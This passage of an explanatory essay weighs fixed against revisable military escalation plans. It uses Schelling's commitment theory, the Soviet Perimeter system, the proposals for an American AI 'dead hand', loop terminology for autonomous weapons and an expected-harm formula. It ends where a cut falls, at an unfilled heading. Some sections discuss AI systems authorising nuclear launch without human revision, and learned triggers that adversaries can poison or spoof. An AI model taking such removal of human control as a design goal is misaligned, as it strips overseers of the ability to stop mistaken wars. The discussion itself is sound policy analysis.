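# Fixed and revisable plans for military escalation, from the mobilizations of 1914 to automated systems

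## What a pre-committed escalation plan is and when it can be changed

A pre-committed escalation plan is a rule, set before a crisis begins, that ties a military response to a triggering event. The trigger might be a missile launch that satellites detect, an army crossing a border, or the loss of all contact with the capital. The response can range from sending bombers aloft to firing nuclear missiles. General staffs wrote such rules long before computers existed. In 1914, the European powers mobilized by timetables their officers had worked out in peacetime. The United States today keeps nuclear weapons ready to launch within minutes, along with a set of attack plans for them. Some weapon systems now automate part of the process, such as detecting the trigger or choosing the target.

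People who study these plans disagree about whether anybody should be able to change one once it is in place. A fixed plan is one that nobody can change or stop after a stated point. A revisable plan is one that an authorised person can still change, delay or stop after it has been set. Even a revisable plan becomes fixed eventually, because nobody can undo an explosion, so the practical disagreement is about how early that point should come.

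### Escalation, deterrence and compellence

RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which is just more violence. By RAND's definition, the Allies' gas attacks in the First World War hardly counted as further escalation, because Germany had already used gas and a reply in kind was expected.

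The threshold therefore depends on what the participants think, which is awkward for anyone writing a plan years ahead. Planners must guess how an adversary will read the response, and they must find an event definite enough to serve as a trigger, which a careful adversary may never supply. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling described "salami tactics", in which one side starts with an intrusion too small to provoke a reaction and enlarges it by degrees, so that no single step sets off the other side's commitment.

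Most pre-committed plans exist to back up a threat. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) divides coercion by threat into deterrence, which prevents the target from doing something, and compellence, which gets the target to do something. Both depend on credibility, which is how likely the target thinks the threat is to be carried out.

Schelling, who proposed the word compellence, used two cars to explain how it differs from deterrence. A driver who parks across a road makes a deterrent threat, and the approaching driver must decide whether to collide. A driver who wants a parked car to move has a harder job, because he must drive too fast to stop while still leaving the other driver time to get out of the way. A deterrent threat can wait behind a trip-wire indefinitely, but a compellent threat needs a deadline and someone to set it in motion.

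Whether a plan can be fixed depends partly on whether it is meant to deter or to compel. A trip-wire can threaten damage out of all proportion to what it protects, since it never goes off if the threat works. A compellent action, as Schelling pointed out, has to stop when the adversary complies, or the adversary has no reason to comply. An unstoppable plan can therefore plausibly serve deterrence, but it is poorly suited to compellence unless the rule itself includes a stopping condition. Deterrence also carries a promise not to attack an adversary who holds back. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that standing still is safe. A plan that goes off on a false alarm breaks that promise by attacking an adversary who did stand still.

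### Five moments in the life of a plan

Whether anyone can change a plan depends on what stage the plan has reached. Someone writes it, someone activates it, an event triggers it, forces carry it out, and eventually no one can recall it. The American plan for responding to a nuclear missile attack is a convenient example because the outline of its procedure is public.

Military planners write the attack options long in advance, and a book of them reportedly travels with the president in a satchel, according to the Congressional Research Service. Changing the plan at this stage takes staff work and political will, but it doesn't have to be done quickly. Successive administrations revised the nuclear plans during and after the Cold War. Legislators can also try to bind the president, and several bills introduced in 2025 aim to restrict the first use of nuclear weapons.

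Switching a plan on means putting it in force, so that its trigger would now have an effect. For American nuclear missiles there is almost no such moment now, because the force stands ready all the time, and reversing that would take an order to bring weapons off alert. The moment is much clearer with the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft, which Horowitz (2025) describes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A person normally controls the gun directly, but if more threats come in than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode in which it engages them by itself. The Soviet Perimeter system, which would pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker if the leadership appeared to be dead, also did nothing until someone activated it.

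Once satellites detect a possible launch, the power to change the plan passes from institutions that had years to revise it to a few analysts and a president who have minutes. Analysts at the North American air defence command in Colorado check the detection against ground radars and calculate where the missile is heading. Hruby and Miller (2021) explain in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that the notification goes no further if the analysts judge the threat to be an error. If they judge it real, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary and senior officers. A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. After subtracting the time needed for detection and for the launch itself, some estimates leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. The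 president can pick a prepared plan, ask for a different one if there is time to prepare it, or wait, since at least the American submarines would probably survive a first strike.

If the president orders a nuclear attack, the order goes with identifying codes to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, and the forces begin to carry it out. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule it. The Congressional Research Service expects that officers who doubted an order's legality would more likely consult the president and get the order changed than refuse it. At this point only the president can change the order, and the change must reach the crews before they launch. That requires a revision channel, meaning the people, procedures and equipment that get a change or stop order to those carrying out the plan. The equipment is part of nuclear command and control,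 the wider arrangement of sensors, communications, people and procedures for ordering or withholding the use of nuclear weapons. By one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the American version consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. An attacker may well be destroying some of these systems while the stop order is being sent.

How late an attack can be called off depends on the weapon. A ballistic missile cannot be recalled or redirected after launch, while a bomber crew can turn back at any time before releasing its weapons, provided the order reaches them. A plan that uses both can therefore still be partly changed after the missiles are launched, until the bombers release their weapons.

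### Options, human involvement and the last moment for change

People call a plan flexible because it contains many options, because a human takes part in it, or because someone can still change it at a late stage. A plan can have any one of these properties without the others.

Giving a president more options before an order is different from letting the president withdraw the order afterward. The first American nuclear war plan left a president very little choice, and planners loosened it by adding alternatives. Once the missiles have been launched, however, a president who had many options can no more stop them than one who had a single plan. It is also possible for a plan with only one option to be revocable. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher describes a proposal under which the president would "decide under attack" by choosing to retaliate while enemy missiles were still coming,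 but ordering the military to hold off until a set later hour. Even if that order contained only one option, the president could withdraw it before then. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt the idea because of the problems it poses for deterrence and for the assurance of allies.

Human involvement is probably the property that people most often mistake for control. A launch cannot happen without American service members, but their task is to confirm that the order is genuine and then carry it out, as they must with every legal launch order. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, described a similar role to Congress in 2021. He said that he would help authenticate a launch order and keep the president informed, but that he was outside the chain of command for it.

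The operator of a Patriot air-defence battery has somewhat more power. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* explains that the system can select targets by itself, using criteria that programmers wrote, but will not engage until a person presses a "Confirm" button. An operator who is free not to press the button can veto the engagement, but the button provides no way to change the criteria. If standing orders require the operator to press it whenever the screen shows a threat, the operator loses the veto too.

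The Phalanx in automatic mode is the opposite case. No human approves individual shots, but an operator who sees something wrong can switch the gun out of that mode.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most writing about military automation describes the human role in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system senses something, decides and acts. A human in the loop must approve each action. A human on the loop watches the system act and can stop it. A human out of the loop can do neither. The Pentagon's categories roughly match these terms. Its "semi-autonomous" weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected, while its autonomous weapons select and engage targets by themselves once someone has activated them. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the autonomous class includes operator-supervised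 systems, so a human may or may not be able to intervene when a weapon is classed as autonomous.

The difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop matters most when the operator does nothing. If the operator is dead, cut off or undecided, a system with a human in the loop does not respond, but one with a human on the loop does. Designers who move a person from one position to the other therefore change what happens by default, even if the person's desk and screen stay the same.

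They can often make that move without changing the hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) discusses the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still had to approve each strike. An order could presumably end that practice overnight. A revision of American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 foresees a shift from systems in which a human initiates the action to systems in which AI initiates it and humans monitor, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In June a Senate committee added limits to its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's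 *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require a means to intervene or terminate and a fail-safe for manual control, and would bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. These rules would keep a human on the loop for conventional weapons and in the loop for nuclear ones.

Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the American directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, would drop terms such as "human in the loop" for everything except nuclear weapons. He argues that they imply continuous human oversight, which even ordinary missiles do not have. His example is a future air-to-air missile that finds its own target with a computer-vision algorithm. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and after that nobody can override it. Whether this counts as having a human in the loop is unclear. *Principles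 into Practice* considers the same question for an existing radar-guided missile and answers that it depends on whether "the loop" means the pilot's decision to launch or the missile's guidance to the target.

The objection is a good one, but it applies more to loose use of the terms than to the terms themselves. The puzzle goes away once the speaker specifies the moment. A human is in the loop when the missile is switched on and out of it from launch onward. Saying only that a system "has a human in the loop" doesn't specify whether that human could still change anything after the trigger.

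### Hard-coded rules and machine learning

When a machine carries out part of the plan, its software can be hard-coded or use machine learning. Hard-coded software follows "if-then" rules that people wrote, such as taking a set action when sensors show a given reading. Aircraft autopilots and the control systems of nuclear power plants work this way. Machine learning extracts patterns from large sets of examples, and its results are probabilistic. Hruby and Miller cite a forecast that automation in nuclear systems will probably stay with written rules because the consequences of failure are so severe.

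Hard-coded and learning systems can both fail suddenly in conditions their makers did not provide for. A hard-coded system fails when no rule covers the situation, and a learning system fails when the situation differs from its training examples. There are almost no real examples of nuclear attack, so engineers would have to simulate many of them. An adversary can also plant misleading data in a learning system's training set, or make the system misclassify an image by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Often nobody can establish why a learning system produced a given result.

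Officials can revise a hard-coded trigger before the system is switched on, because they can read it, argue about it and strike out a clause. They can only test a learned trigger, and tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Review before use is therefore less useful for learned triggers, and it matters more that someone can intervene later. Engineers can build either kind of system with or without a stop control.

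### The three positions

Defenders of fixed plans argue that a threat deters best when the adversary knows that nobody can call it off. They think a state should give up the power to revise its plan at a stated point and make this known. Defenders of revisable plans respond that warnings are sometimes false and no planner foresees every crisis, so an authorised person should be able to change, delay or stop the response for as long as the weapons physically allow. The middle position is to prepare detailed plans in advance but require a human decision to launch nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and China have all publicly committed to some form of this position, which does not specify how long anyone can still stop the response once it has started.

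## The case for plans that nobody can revise

The argument for fixed plans begins with threats that would be ruinous to carry out. Few people doubt that a country will fight an invader, but it is harder to believe that it will risk its own cities for another country. Schelling said in 1966 that nobody seemed to question whether American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen question whether the United States would fire missiles at Russia over an attack on France. Their doubt was reasonable, because once Soviet troops were in Paris, the threat would already have failed to deter, and carrying it out would have brought Soviet missiles down on American cities. A president deciding at that moment might well have held back, and Soviet leaders could have predicted this.

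Defenders of fixed plans want to remove the moment when a state decides whether to respond. They argue that if the state has to respond, its adversary can't count on it having second thoughts. The adversary is therefore deterred, and the state never has to carry out its terrible response. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, later the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), noted the odd consequence that the more certain a state is to carry out such a threat, the less likely it is to have to.

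### How giving up a choice can help

Schelling explained the logic with a house sale. A buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. If he just says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him, because he would still gain by paying $19,000. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. He shows the seller the contract, and the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

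But, as Schelling also pointed out, the seller can look for the third person and offer him a little money to cancel the bet. Anyone who can lift a commitment becomes the person to bargain with. Defenders of fixed plans see a president who can still stop the response as that person. After an attack, the threat can no longer deter, and both sides would like a way out of it. An adversary who expects this will discount the threat from the start. Schelling therefore advised leaving as little room as possible for discretion and tying the threat to acts that everyone can see.

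Schelling thought Berlin showed what can happen when a commitment is vague. Western troops occupied West Berlin, so the Western commitment to it was definite, but the commitment to the city as a whole was vague. When the Wall went up, Western governments could interpret their obligation as not requiring force, and he suspected that the Soviets had expected them to do so.

Armies have long used the same tactic by cutting off their own retreat. Xenophon, the Greek commander, placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine so the enemy would see that his men had to fight. In the 1950s Chiang Kai-shek moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island they could hardly have left under fire. This committed him to defending the island and probably committed the United States to helping him.

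Some governments have written the tactic into standing orders. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilize after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to assume that any order to stop was false. A Swiss order of April 1940 told every soldier to treat any indication that the country would not fight as enemy propaganda. Under such orders, the government can still reach its forces by radio and telephone, but it can't call off the plan because they must not believe an order to stop. An invader who captured the cabinet would gain nothing by making it announce a surrender. Schelling thought the orders were mainly for discipline and morale, but he saw that they could also deter, and he called such techniques potentially quite dangerous.

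### The game of chicken

The standard model of this tactic is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. The table gives A's result first in each pair, and higher numbers are better.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A goes straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to swerve, A does better by going straight, which brings 4 instead of 3. If A expects B to go straight, A does better by swerving, which brings 2 instead of 1. B is in the same position, so each driver has to guess what the other will do.

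Suppose A tears off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window while B is watching. B knows that A will go straight, so B can get 2 by swerving or 1 by going straight. B swerves, and A gets 4. A wins by having fewer options than B. A has left B the final opportunity to avoid an accident, and Schelling compared this to the legal doctrine of "last clear chance", under which the person who had that opportunity is responsible for the accident.

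The trick works only if A cannot undo it and B knows about it. If there is a spare wheel under the seat, B can keep going, expecting A to fit it and settle for 2. If A throws away the wheel secretly, B may guess that A will swerve, go straight and kill them both. The plot of Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* depends on this second mistake. The Soviet Union has a machine that will answer a nuclear attack automatically but has not told the Americans, so the machine deters nobody and destroys the world (Field 2019, *Strangelove redux*).

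B does not have to be certain that A will go straight. If the numbers measure how much each result is worth, and *p* is the chance B gives to A going straight, then swerving is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p* to B and going straight is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*. Swerving is better when *p* is above one half. If a crash is much worse than in the table, with a value of −100 instead of 1, B should swerve once *p* is above about 1 percent.

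In Chicken, a driver with no steering wheel goes straight whatever the other driver does, so the game leaves out the promise to spare an adversary who holds back. Suppose that peace is worth 4 to the defender and 3 to the adversary. An attack without retaliation gives the defender 2 and the adversary 4, and an attack followed by retaliation gives each of them 1. A defender who is free to choose after the attack will take 2 over 1, so the adversary attacks. If the defender is bound to retaliate, the adversary gets 1 by attacking and 3 by holding back, so it holds back. Schelling showed with a game of this kind that the commitment has to be conditional, so a fixed plan needs a trigger that goes off if and only if there is an attack.

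### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, took the argument to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device, buried deep underground, that could destroy all human life. A computer would set it off if sensors around the United States detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the country. Kahn granted that the device would have many of the qualities people want in a deterrent. It would be frightening and hard to doubt, and no attacker could escape its response.

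Kahn rejected the machine because nobody could control it. Deterrence can fail through accident, miscalculation or an opponent who does not care about the consequences, and the machine would then kill too many people, too automatically, with no chance for anyone to step in. His objection holds even if the machine deters better than anything else. For example, if a fixed plan cut the yearly chance of a nuclear attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 but made the resulting war more than ten times as deadly, the expected number of deaths would rise. Anyone defending a fixed plan therefore has to show that it makes war much rarer and that it doesn't make the remaining wars too much worse.

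Schelling was also wary of automatic threats, although people often cite him in support of them. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." Schelling accepted that such talk could intimidate people, but he doubted that the United States should copy it. He preferred a persuasive sequence of threatened responses to a reputation for impulsiveness. He also argued that anyone threatening catastrophe for every broken rule would have to be sure that the Soviet leaders understood the consequences and had control over themselves.

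### Tying hands and sinking costs

Automatic launch is one of several ways to make a threat believable, and the political scientist James Fearon's 1997 distinction between tying hands and sinking costs helps to classify it. A leader ties his hands by doing something that will hurt him only if he backs down later, such as making a public promise that voters would punish him for breaking. He sinks costs by spending money that he can't recover whatever happens later, for example by mobilizing troops. Sunk costs show that he cares about the issue, since a leader who didn't care would not have spent the money, but only tied hands give him a new reason to fight when the crisis comes. In Fearon's model, leaders did better on average by tying their hands, even though this created a greater risk of war.

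President Kennedy limited his own options in a speech in October 1962 by announcing that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack requiring full retaliation against the Soviet Union. Schelling pointed out that this probably contradicted Kennedy's own policy of proportionate response. But he did not find the threat entirely incredible, and he thought that just announcing it must have made all-out war after a single explosion somewhat more likely.

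Schwartz and Horowitz class automated nuclear launch as a way of tying hands, and compare it to throwing the steering wheel out of the car. It is an extreme case because a leader who has handed the launch to a machine that nobody can switch off cannot back down, whereas Kennedy could have gone back on his speech and suffered a loss of reputation. Building the machine also sinks costs, but those costs would show an adversary only that the state had paid for it, not that anyone had switched it on.

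### Decapitation and short warning

Even a leader who wants to retaliate might be unable to. Decapitation, an attack that kills the leadership or cuts its links to its forces, could leave working missiles with nobody to order their launch. An adversary who thinks this might succeed has a reason to try it. A plan that goes ahead without new orders removes that reason. The defender also gives up less than driver A does by giving up the steering wheel, because a dead president couldn't make any choices anyway.

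A plan to retaliate that nobody can revise might even make a crisis safer. Leaders who expect to die in the first minutes of a war are under pressure to launch as soon as they receive a warning, which may be false. If they trust that retaliation will follow their deaths, they can wait to see whether any bombs land. This is one explanation for Perimeter, the Soviet system also known as Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory before it handed over launch authority, so a warning alone would not have been enough.

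### The proposal for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, made the best-known recent call for automatic retaliation in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (August 2019). They argued that hypersonic weapons and hard-to-detect cruise missiles might soon leave a president too little time to respond to an attack. They proposed an artificial intelligence system that would detect an attack, choose a response from options the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces to carry it out.

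They presented this as one of four options. The United States could also build forces better able to survive a first strike, for instance by putting its land-based missiles on roads and railways. It could strike first if intelligence indicated that an attack was coming. They called this contrary to American values but possibly better than the destruction of American society. Or it could station missiles close to its adversaries, to put them under the same time pressure and push them toward arms control.

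The article is more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that artificial intelligence had many failures and that no system could learn nuclear war by playing it over and over, as a computer learns the board game Go. They said their main concern was that the shrinking decision time be addressed, by whatever means.

Their March 2024 article in War on the Rocks, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, was firmer and described what the president would do. Soon after the election, the president would go through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each, which the system would store. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the stored response that best fitted the attack under way. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a response and authorise the launch by itself. In a crisis, the president could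 switch it to automatic and tell the adversary so, which meets Schelling's requirement that the other driver see the wheel go out of the window.

In 2025, Lowther described a narrower version to Michael Hirsh of Politico, in an article also published as Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025). The system would respond automatically if it lost contact with the president. He said this was how Perimeter worked, although in most descriptions of Perimeter, officers take the final step. He also doubted that such a system was any more dangerous than relying on a president who had never practised for a nuclear war and had five minutes to decide.

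The 2024 plan is less fixed than the name "dead hand" suggests. The president could revise the stored responses in peacetime, and nothing in the proposal prevents a switch back to manual control during a crisis. An adversary could hope to frighten the president into switching, much as driver B hopes that A has a spare wheel. Lowther and McGiffin also want several differently designed algorithms to agree before an assessment goes forward, with a human stepping in if they disagree. This is a sensible precaution against false alarms, but if the algorithms disagree and the human is dead, the response presumably stalls, so an attacker would gain by confusing just one of them.

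The 2019 version has a different weakness. Leaders could wait under Perimeter because its sensors checked for actual explosions. As Field observed, the American system might act before one, based on its own assessment of incoming weapons. It would therefore lose the main safety advantage of automatic retaliation, which is that nobody has to act on a warning.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed the starting point, arguing that the new Russian weapons had barely changed the danger to American command. The Avangard, a hypersonic glider, is slower over a long flight than an ordinary ballistic missile and so gives more warning. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, cannot reach an air base in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast are a real but old problem. O'Brien also thought that an automated system would be at its worst in a crisis. Unlike a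 Go program, which has accurate information about the whole board, it would depend on sensors that adversaries would be feeding false data and that a conventional war might be destroying.

He listed other ways to survive decapitation, including mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, and sealed letters of instruction aboard missile submarines. The letters allow a state's leaders to give orders that take effect after their deaths, without a machine to carry them out.

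Horowitz told Field that the United States could tolerate shorter warning because it had a secure second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could be used in reply. Lowther and McGiffin answered that a second strike comes only after a first strike has killed many Americans. That is true, but an automatic launch wouldn't save those people either, because missiles fired in reply don't stop the ones already on their way. It would let the United States use its land-based missiles before they were destroyed, but that adds little to the punishment an attacker already expects from American submarines. The decapitation argument is more persuasive for a state with a small arsenal, few command posts and no reliable submarines.

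American law has gone against the proposal. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*.

### What happens if both sides commit

One objection to the steering-wheel tactic is that both drivers can use it. If they throw out their wheels at the same time, neither can swerve and both get 1. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by post, each bound by an offer as soon as they sign it. If one signs while the other's letter is still on its way, they can end up bound to incompatible positions. Two governments would run the same risk if each could activate a system before learning that the other had done so.

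Schelling answered that people who see this danger become more reluctant to commit. The payoffs are consistent with this up to a point. Deciding whether to throw out the wheel is itself a game of chicken. A driver who does it alone gets 4, both get 1 if both do it, and they can still get 3 each if neither does. A driver who thinks the other is about to commit should therefore hold off, but one who thinks the other is hesitating should hurry to commit, so the same reasoning can start a race.

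A better reply is that deterrent commitments don't have to conflict. Two states could each own a machine that fires only after nuclear explosions on its own territory, and both machines could sit idle for decades as long as neither state attacked the other. Commitments conflict when the two sides cannot satisfy both, as when each state commits to hold the same island and to fire unless the other leaves by Friday. That is a further reason not to use fixed plans for compellence, and it rules them out for deterrence wherever the two sides disagree about who holds which territory. Where they agree, two fixed plans can coexist as long as a false alarm doesn't trigger either one.

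### Bluffing about the machine

A leader who says that the machine is on may be lying, since the lie could bring the benefits of commitment without the danger. Adversaries could easily suspect this. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that the power to launch nuclear weapons is presumably the last thing a national leader would hand to a computer, though Perimeter shows that a government can at least consider it. The buyer of the house could prove his commitment with a contract, but a state could prove its own only by opening the system to inspection. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) think a state is very unlikely to share the code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it.

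Proponents give several reasons why an adversary might believe a leader who claims to have a plan that nobody can revise. Advances in artificial intelligence make the claim technically plausible. A leader who is losing a war, or an autocrat who distrusts his own officers, might accept the risk of such a plan. Announcing it publicly puts the leader's reputation at stake, since a government caught lying would have trouble making the same threat again. Spies or intercepted messages may also help the adversary check the claim.

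Their best reply is that the adversary doesn't have to be sure the plan can't be revised, and they read their survey experiments on automated threats as support for this. The payoffs in a game of chicken also support it. If a crash is worth −100 to driver B, B should swerve whenever the chance that driver A's steering wheel is really gone is above 1 percent, so even a claim that B thinks is probably a bluff can make B swerve.

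This reply also supports the case against fixed plans. If a 1 percent chance is enough to deter an adversary, a president who keeps full control of the missiles may already create that chance, because no adversary can rule out anger, confusion or a threat that leaves something to chance. A real machine adds the most deterrence when the adversary is almost certain that the human would back down.

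## The case for keeping plans revisable

Defenders of revisable plans can accept most of Schelling's logic, but they object that whoever fixes a plan has to decide in advance which events will warrant the response. The response then follows even if the warning is false, the enemy has offered to stop, or the government's aims have changed since the war began.

### What planners cannot foresee

In October 1960 a new American early-warning radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with a probability of 99.9 percent. Its signals had bounced off the Moon, which was rising over Norway, and its designers had evidently not provided for such an echo. The station corrected the report before anyone told the president. The political scientist Nathan Orlando retells the incident in an article for the journal *Survival*, which RTVI's *Американский Think Tank* summarises in Russian.

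*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) gives a similar example from 2007. When eight American F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line, a software fault disabled their navigation, fuel subsystems and some of their communications.

A rule for responding to a nuclear attack would be even harder to write. There are no records of a country preparing a surprise nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed rival, so the rule's writers cannot be sure which warning signs to include. Intelligence services can track a large military mobilization, but they cannot know what leaders intend, and the leaders may not have decided yet. Horowitz and his co-authors also point out that a country preparing to strike first might look much like one preparing to launch because it thinks it is about to be hit. A rule that confused the two would trigger an attack on a country that was acting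 out of fear.

A KGB computer program called VRYAN compared Soviet and American strength to tell Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send in information that fitted the leaders' belief that the United States was seeking first-strike superiority, and the program's results then reinforced that belief. Its answer would have been wrong even if every sensor had worked perfectly. People could ignore the answer because VRYAN only gave advice, but they could not have done so if a fixed plan had been tied to its output.

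People can also take account of things that no rule mentions. In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported with its highest confidence level that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought the odds of a real attack were about even, and he reported a malfunction. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, attribute his decision to his understanding of the context, since five missiles were suspiciously few and the ground radars had not detected them. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, similarly distinguishes detecting a launch, which AI may do well, from judging whether it is a threat, which takes political and military knowledge that AI may lack.

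A defender of fixed plans could answer that both of Petrov's reasons could be written into a rule. The machine could disregard small salvos and wait for radar confirmation, and the United States already checks a possible attack with two independent kinds of sensor. This answer is partly right, since each false alarm can improve the next version of the trigger. But engineers usually discover a missing clause when something goes wrong, and with nuclear weapons they may not get the chance to add it. A catch-all clause telling the machine to do nothing if anything looks odd doesn't solve the problem either, because somebody, or some algorithm that nobody can test on a real attack, would have to judge what counts as odd.

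### Offers and aims that change after the trigger

Even when the attack is real, a government may have good reason to stop its response, for example if the attacker offers terms. Horowitz and colleagues illustrate this with Russia's Poseidon torpedo, which at its reported top speed of 70 knots would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait and about 57 hours from the Barents Sea. If Russia could not recall it, Russian diplomats might spend two days negotiating an end to a war while a nuclear weapon was still on its way to an American city. The Americans would have little reason to accept a ceasefire that the Russian government could not keep.

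The more general argument is older than nuclear weapons. In *On War*, published in 1832, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz described war as an instrument of policy and thought it contrary to common sense to put the military point of view above the political one. He also wrote that a government's aims can change greatly during a war, even completely, because they depend on how the fighting goes and on what seems likely to happen next. A government that went to war to recover a province might settle for half of it after a bad winter. A plan written before the war can serve only the aims the government had then.

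Some soldiers have disagreed. After President Truman removed him from command during the Korean War, General Douglas MacArthur told Congress that a country forced into war has no alternative but to use every available means to end it swiftly. If he was right, politicians who change their aims during a war mostly hinder the effort to end it.

Clausewitz's point carries more weight the longer a war lasts. Over several years, aims may change many times, and a plan that nobody could alter would be absurd. In a missile exchange that ends within an hour, there may be no time to make an offer or reconsider, and the case for revisable plans then rests almost entirely on the risk of false alarms. Many plans fall between these cases because they use slow weapons or attack in stages. Orlando draws on Schelling and Bernard Brodie, another early nuclear strategist, for the view that deterrence itself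 depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess.

### The trade-off in numbers

Nuclear forces face what specialists call the always/never dilemma. They must always be ready to launch when ordered and must never launch by accident, and the political scientist Scott Sagan considered it effectively impossible to meet both demands. Fixing a plan in advance makes forces more likely to launch when ordered, but it also makes an accidental launch more likely. Simple algebra shows when the added readiness is worth the added risk.

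Let *a*₀ be the yearly chance of a real attack if the plan is revisable, and *a*₁ the lower chance if it is fixed. Let *f* be the yearly chance of a false alarm that meets the plan's trigger. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of those false alarms that people catch in time to stop the response. *D* is the harm from a real attack, and *W* is the harm from a war that starts by mistake.

With a revisable plan, only the false alarms that people miss lead to war, so the expected harm in a year is

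*a*₀*D* + (1 − *c*)*fW*.

With a fixed plan, every false alarm that meets the trigger leads to war, and the expected harm is

*a*₁*D* + *fW*.

If everything else is equal, the fixed plan is better only if the second sum is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

(*a*₀ − *a*₁)*D* > *cfW*.

Choosing between a fixed and a revisable plan means weighing the harm from attacks that the fixed plan deters against the harm from mistaken wars that people would have prevented under the revisable one. False alarms that people would not have recognized as false don't affect the comparison, because they start a war under either plan.

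Suppose, with invented numbers, that fixing the plan cuts the yearly chance of attack by 0.1 percentage points, the yearly chance of a false alarm is 1 percent, people catch 90 percent of false alarms, and *D* and *W* are equal. The left side is 0.001 and the right side is 0.009. Over a thousand years, the fixed plan would on average prevent one attack and start nine wars that people would have stopped. The next table shows how much each number would have to change, with the others fixed, to make the two sides equal.

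| | Invented value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the yearly chance of attack (*a*₀ − *a*₁) | 0.1 points | 0.9 points |
| Yearly chance of a false alarm (*f*) | 1% | about 0.11% |
| Catch rate (*c*) | 90% | 10% |
| Harm of an attack relative to a mistaken war (*D*/*W*) | 1 | 9 |

A low catch rate reverses the result. If people catch only 5 percent of false alarms, the right side falls to 0.0005, and the fixed plan prevents twice as much harm as it adds. An operator who approves whatever the screen shows catches none, so keeping him in place gives up some deterrence without stopping any false alarms. The result also reverses if the fixed plan deters attacks much more effectively. If it cuts the yearly chance of attack by a full percentage point, the left side rises to 0.010, and the fixed plan is slightly better even with a 90 percent catch rate.

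That gain is limited, however, because a plan cannot deter more attacks than would otherwise happen. If the other invented numbers stay the same, a state that faces less than a 0.9 percent yearly chance of attack would do worse with a fixed plan even if it deterred every attack. Anyone who favors a fixed plan has to believe that an attack is fairly likely without it, that people are bad at catching mistakes, or that the trigger hardly ever gives a false alarm.

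The last of these is probably the most promising for defenders of fixed plans. The break-even value of *f* is one false alarm in about 900 years. A machine that responds to warnings of distant launches seems to have no hope of achieving so low a rate, but this is less clear for one that waits for nuclear explosions on its own country's territory, as Perimeter did. Depp and Scharre object that even Perimeter made it easier for an accident to end in nuclear war.

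If the adversary doesn't believe in the machine, the machine can't influence what the adversary does, so *a*₀ and *a*₁ are equal. The left side is then zero, and the fixed plan is worse than the revisable one as long as people would catch at least some false alarms.

### What the formula leaves out

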